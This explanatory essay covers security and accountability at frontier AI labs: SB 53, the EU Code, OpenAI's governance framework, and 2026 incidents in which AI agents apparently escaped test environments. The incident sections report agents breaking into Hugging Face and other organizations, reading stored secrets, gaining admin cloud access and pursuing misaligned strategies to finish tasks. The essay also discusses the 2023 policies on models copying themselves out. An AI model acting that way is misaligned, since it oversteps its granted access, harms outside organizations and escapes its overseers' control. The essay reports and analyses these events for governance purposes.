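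The Code also goes furthest on responsibility. It separates overseeing the risk, managing it, monitoring it and providing assurance, much as the three lines of defense model does. It suggests that executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates, and that an executive who runs neither monitors those risks. At OpenAI, neither Mark Chen, who runs research, nor Brockman, who runs products, would fit the monitoring role. OpenAI could give it to someone else, such as a chief compliance officer, or justify a different arrangement.

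California's law leaves more to the company. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes some of the company's own promises legal duties, which helps a CISO whose manager wants to ignore a published rule. It also gives the company a reason to write rules that are hard to break.

SB 53 has a large gap on theft, because a company has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If spies copied the nerve-agent model but never used it, the company might not have to report the theft under that clause. The EU Code treats stolen weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company should report within five days of learning of it.

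New York's legislature passed a bill requiring AI developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, which would have given outsiders someone to hold accountable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which has no such requirement, and the final New York law doesn't have one either. The law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has experience with designated officers because it enforces the rule that financial companies' CISOs must report to their boards.

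### OpenAI's answer to the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. Its list of security measures closely follows the Code's headings: protecting unreleased weights, restricting the tools that can access them, guarding against insiders and testing the controls. The measures include encryption, limits on how fast staff can use those tools, screening of employees and contractors, and simulated attacks.

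The published framework doesn't include a security goal of the kind the Code describes. It mentions insiders but doesn't specify whether the defenses should stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Multi-party approval appears only as an example of an access control, so if Brockman exempted a launch team from the two-person rule, it would be hard to prove from this text that OpenAI had violated its framework. OpenAI calls the document a public summary for EU purposes, so a confidential version may include more.

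OpenAI names legal entities rather than executives as responsible for compliance. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU Code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. Outsiders can therefore tell which company a regulator should pursue, but not who decided that the model weights were safe.

The CISO is one of several people who may propose changes to the framework. The others include the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. OpenAI's lawyers manage the process, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. The security and safety chiefs can therefore propose rules on equal terms, but neither can approve or block them. It is unclear who now leads Preparedness, since its former head has moved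 to other work.

Not For Private Gain calls the document a watered-down version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It points out that the older policy requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level, and the new one doesn't. OpenAI says the new framework meets the legal baseline and that it will keep using the older one where its own practices go further. That is a fair distinction, but the penalties apply to the document OpenAI wrote for the law, so a regulator may be unable to enforce the stricter promises. If the European Commission opens its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, they will be an early test of the EU's powers.

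### What outsiders can verify

The auditors who come closest to checking the security team work for certification firms. OpenAI reports that it is certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit might catch engineers approving each other's access without reading the requests, if its scope includes that control. It doesn't normally simulate an attack by a leading state agency, which RAND's SL4 is supposed to withstand.

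Public ratings rely on less evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts grade companies using public documents and survey answers. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The index's six categories include safety frameworks and governance, but none is devoted to protecting model weights. The graders could confirm that a company had published a security policy or answered a question about it, but they couldn't test whether the policy would prevent theft. A company with good documents and weak security could therefore outscore one with stronger security but poorer documents.

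## When the intruder is the company's own AI model

A model can also escape without anyone stealing it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both took this possibility into account in their 2023 policies. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, had left test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Security staff know how to close the gap an agent used, but safety staff are more likely to know why the agent was looking for one. This makes it harder to decide who should answer for the failure than it would be after an ordinary theft.

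### Escape in the 2023 policies

In 2023, Anthropic gave two examples of "containment risks", its term for the risks of merely having a powerful model. One was a model that could help produce weapons of mass destruction if someone stole it. The other was a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". Grouping them makes sense because a model that copies itself outside the company leaves the company in the same position as a theft does.

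However, Anthropic wrote the main security standard to guard against theft. Its summary of ASL-3 specified how hard theft had to be for criminals and for states, but not how hard escape had to be for the model. A model on the company's own servers is more like an employee than a burglar because it starts with some access.

Anthropic's test for dangerous autonomy didn't depend on the company's security. A model reached the threshold if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to gathering resources and surviving in the real world, assuming nobody tried to stop it.

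OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 took the opposite approach. One of its criteria for critical risk was that a model could copy itself out "under current prevailing security", so whether a model counted as critical depended partly on how good the security team was.

Suppose two companies train identical models. The first company's model can't get past the limits on outgoing data, so it isn't critical by this criterion. The second company's model is critical because an engineer has left an unguarded connection that it could use. If the first company's CISO then discovers a similar connection, that company's model becomes critical until engineers close the gap, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

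Defining the risk this way makes sense because the chance of an escape depends on the defenses. It also gives researchers a reason to support the security team, since a critical rating could halt their work. But it makes the security team's opinion of its own controls part of the model's risk score. If the team overrates those controls, the company may give the model too low a score and also guard it too weakly. The nerve-agent test doesn't have this problem, because a model's ability in chemistry doesn't depend on how secure the servers are.

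OpenAI had replaced the 2023 framework by the time of the 2026 incident, so the clause no longer applied as written. But the incident suggests that "prevailing security" is hard to judge. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to a test, not trying to copy themselves. Some experts still thought the company might have passed its own limits, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, July 2026).

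### What the companies disclosed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that models in an internal test of hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organizations on July 27, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

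| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face, and four accounts on other services | Three organizations, which Anthropic didn't name |
| Who found it | The security team | Staff reviewing past tests |
| Outside investigators | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | Irregular, its testing partner; a METR review planned |
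| Work that the company paused | Part of the training of its latest models intended for release | Cybersecurity tests and some training |
| Staff it moved | An unstated number, to security, safety and alignment | 150 product engineers, mainly to security |

OpenAI divided the outside work by subject. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, checked the findings about what the models had done on the networks. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, studied the models' behavior and published their own report.

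Anthropic's disclosure doesn't identify which internal team carried out its review. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) attributes the disclosure to the Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude for dangerous abilities. If that's right, a safety team gave the public account of what Anthropic first described as mainly an operational failure.

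Another case occurred during testing by a third organization, the UK AI Security Institute, which reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model's internet access was intentional in this case. A company's security team has little control over a government's test, but its alignment researchers are still responsible for how the model behaves during it.

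### From security incident to alignment problem

Both companies changed their description of what had gone wrong. In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). By August 31 it was describing a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. One of these was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. OpenAI at first saw a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

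How a company labels an incident affects who has to fix it. The CISO, who at OpenAI reportedly works for Greg Brockman, is responsible for security failures, while the safety and alignment teams under Mark Chen are responsible for misaligned behavior. If OpenAI had kept its first description of the incident, the work might have stayed mostly with the CISO.

The incidents suggest that security also depends on safety. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, its models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was real. Anthropic warned against reading much into three separate cases. But security teams have much less to stop when a model rarely tries to escape, and a CISO can't produce such a model.

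### The case for joint ownership

Much of the argument for sharing responsibility comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that agents' behavior may not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Responding to such behavior can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training.

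The best evidence for this is what happened in early July. On July 5 the security team opened an incident after agents had overloaded an internal service. Over two days the team closed the weaknesses it knew about. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

That repair treated the agents as a fault in the infrastructure. An alignment researcher might have asked why the models kept trying to get out, and whether the tests should resume with the same models. OpenAI says nobody yet understood what the behavior meant for alignment. Alignment staff working alone could have made the opposite mistake and spent weeks retraining the model without closing the connection.

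Joint ownership would also help before a test begins. Capability testers can tell the security team how strong an attacker the new model is likely to be, and the security team can tell them whether the test environment could contain it. Under the 2023 criterion, the risk score already depended on both assessments.

### The case for one accountable owner

The warnings that OpenAI missed suggest the opposite. One came in late May, when the agents' message board was spotted. On June 27 a separate alert reached the on-call staff, who investigated and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Several groups had some of the information, and it isn't clear that anyone was responsible for combining it.

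Involving more teams in each response won't necessarily fix this. The security engineers may assume the alignment staff have judged the behavior harmless, while the alignment staff assume security has contained it. Equifax had a similar gap between its legal and IT departments before its breach.

There may also be little time to consult. Much of the activity at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to Constantin. If an alert arrives overnight, someone has to be able to stop the test without first getting two divisions to agree. Afterward, the board needs to know whom to ask about the decision.

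It is less obvious who that person should be. A CISO can disconnect the machines and doesn't need the test results, but may not recognize strange behavior by a model. A head of research understands the model better but wants the test to finish. OpenAI's head of safety now works in the research division, and would therefore be stopping work that matters to their own superiors.

One of these arguments is mostly about expertise and the other about authority, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company could require several teams to investigate while naming one person who decides. It could also let almost any responder stop a test, since a false alarm wastes only some hours of work, and reserve the decision to restart for a named executive who has heard from both sides. That executive would have had to sign off on the restart on July 7. This combination seems better than following either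 argument alone, though the evidence comes mainly from one incident and from OpenAI's own account of it.

### What the companies have chosen

OpenAI has moved toward a joint response. Its promised escalation rules are meant to "clarify decision rights" over isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart. For the most severe alerts, it calls together researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published who has the final say if they disagree.

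In its technical report, the company wrote that some early signs "could have triggered" faster action, but in its blog post the same day, it wrote "should have". The second wording comes closer to accepting fault, though neither identifies who was at fault. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covered containment, alignment, monitoring and incident response together.

The models had used Irregular's test environment after Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about its setup. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which settles the matter between the two companies but not who is responsible inside Anthropic. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

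Moving 150 product engineers to security may have been fairly easy for Anthropic, because its technology chief oversees both product engineering and security. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that alignment and security must both mature faster than the models' capabilities. The move adds many people to security but not to alignment, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have put one executive in charge of both.

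### Reorganization and the security sprint

OpenAI was writing its new rules while the teams they would apply to were changing. According to Axios, Wired reported that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganization as the escapes came to light. The missed warnings of May and June came before the July reorganization, so it can't explain them. But a rule that lists the teams that must respond is easy to break by accident when those teams keep getting new managers.

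The security sprint that OpenAI announced with Cathedral on November 2 will test OpenAI's own systems. A quarter of its product engineers took part in the previous sprint, and the company plans to more than quadruple what it pays outsiders who report critical flaws, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). OpenAI hasn't given a start date, and it is unclear which executive is in charge.

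OpenAI presents the sprint as security work, but it could also produce useful evidence for the safety teams. Having OpenAI's models attack its defenses is close to testing whether a model could escape under current security. The day after the announcement, Reuters reported that, according to people familiar with OpenAI, the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal test environments. OpenAI replied that its internal tools now receive regular reviews.

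### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission may make OpenAI and Anthropic explain their arrangements. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its earlier questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

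The Commission's AI Office had sent those questions in October, after deciding that the documents the companies volunteered weren't enough. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Neither the CISO nor the head of safety can answer all of them alone.

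*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the agents got out. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI may have the stronger claim to the exemption, because it never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.
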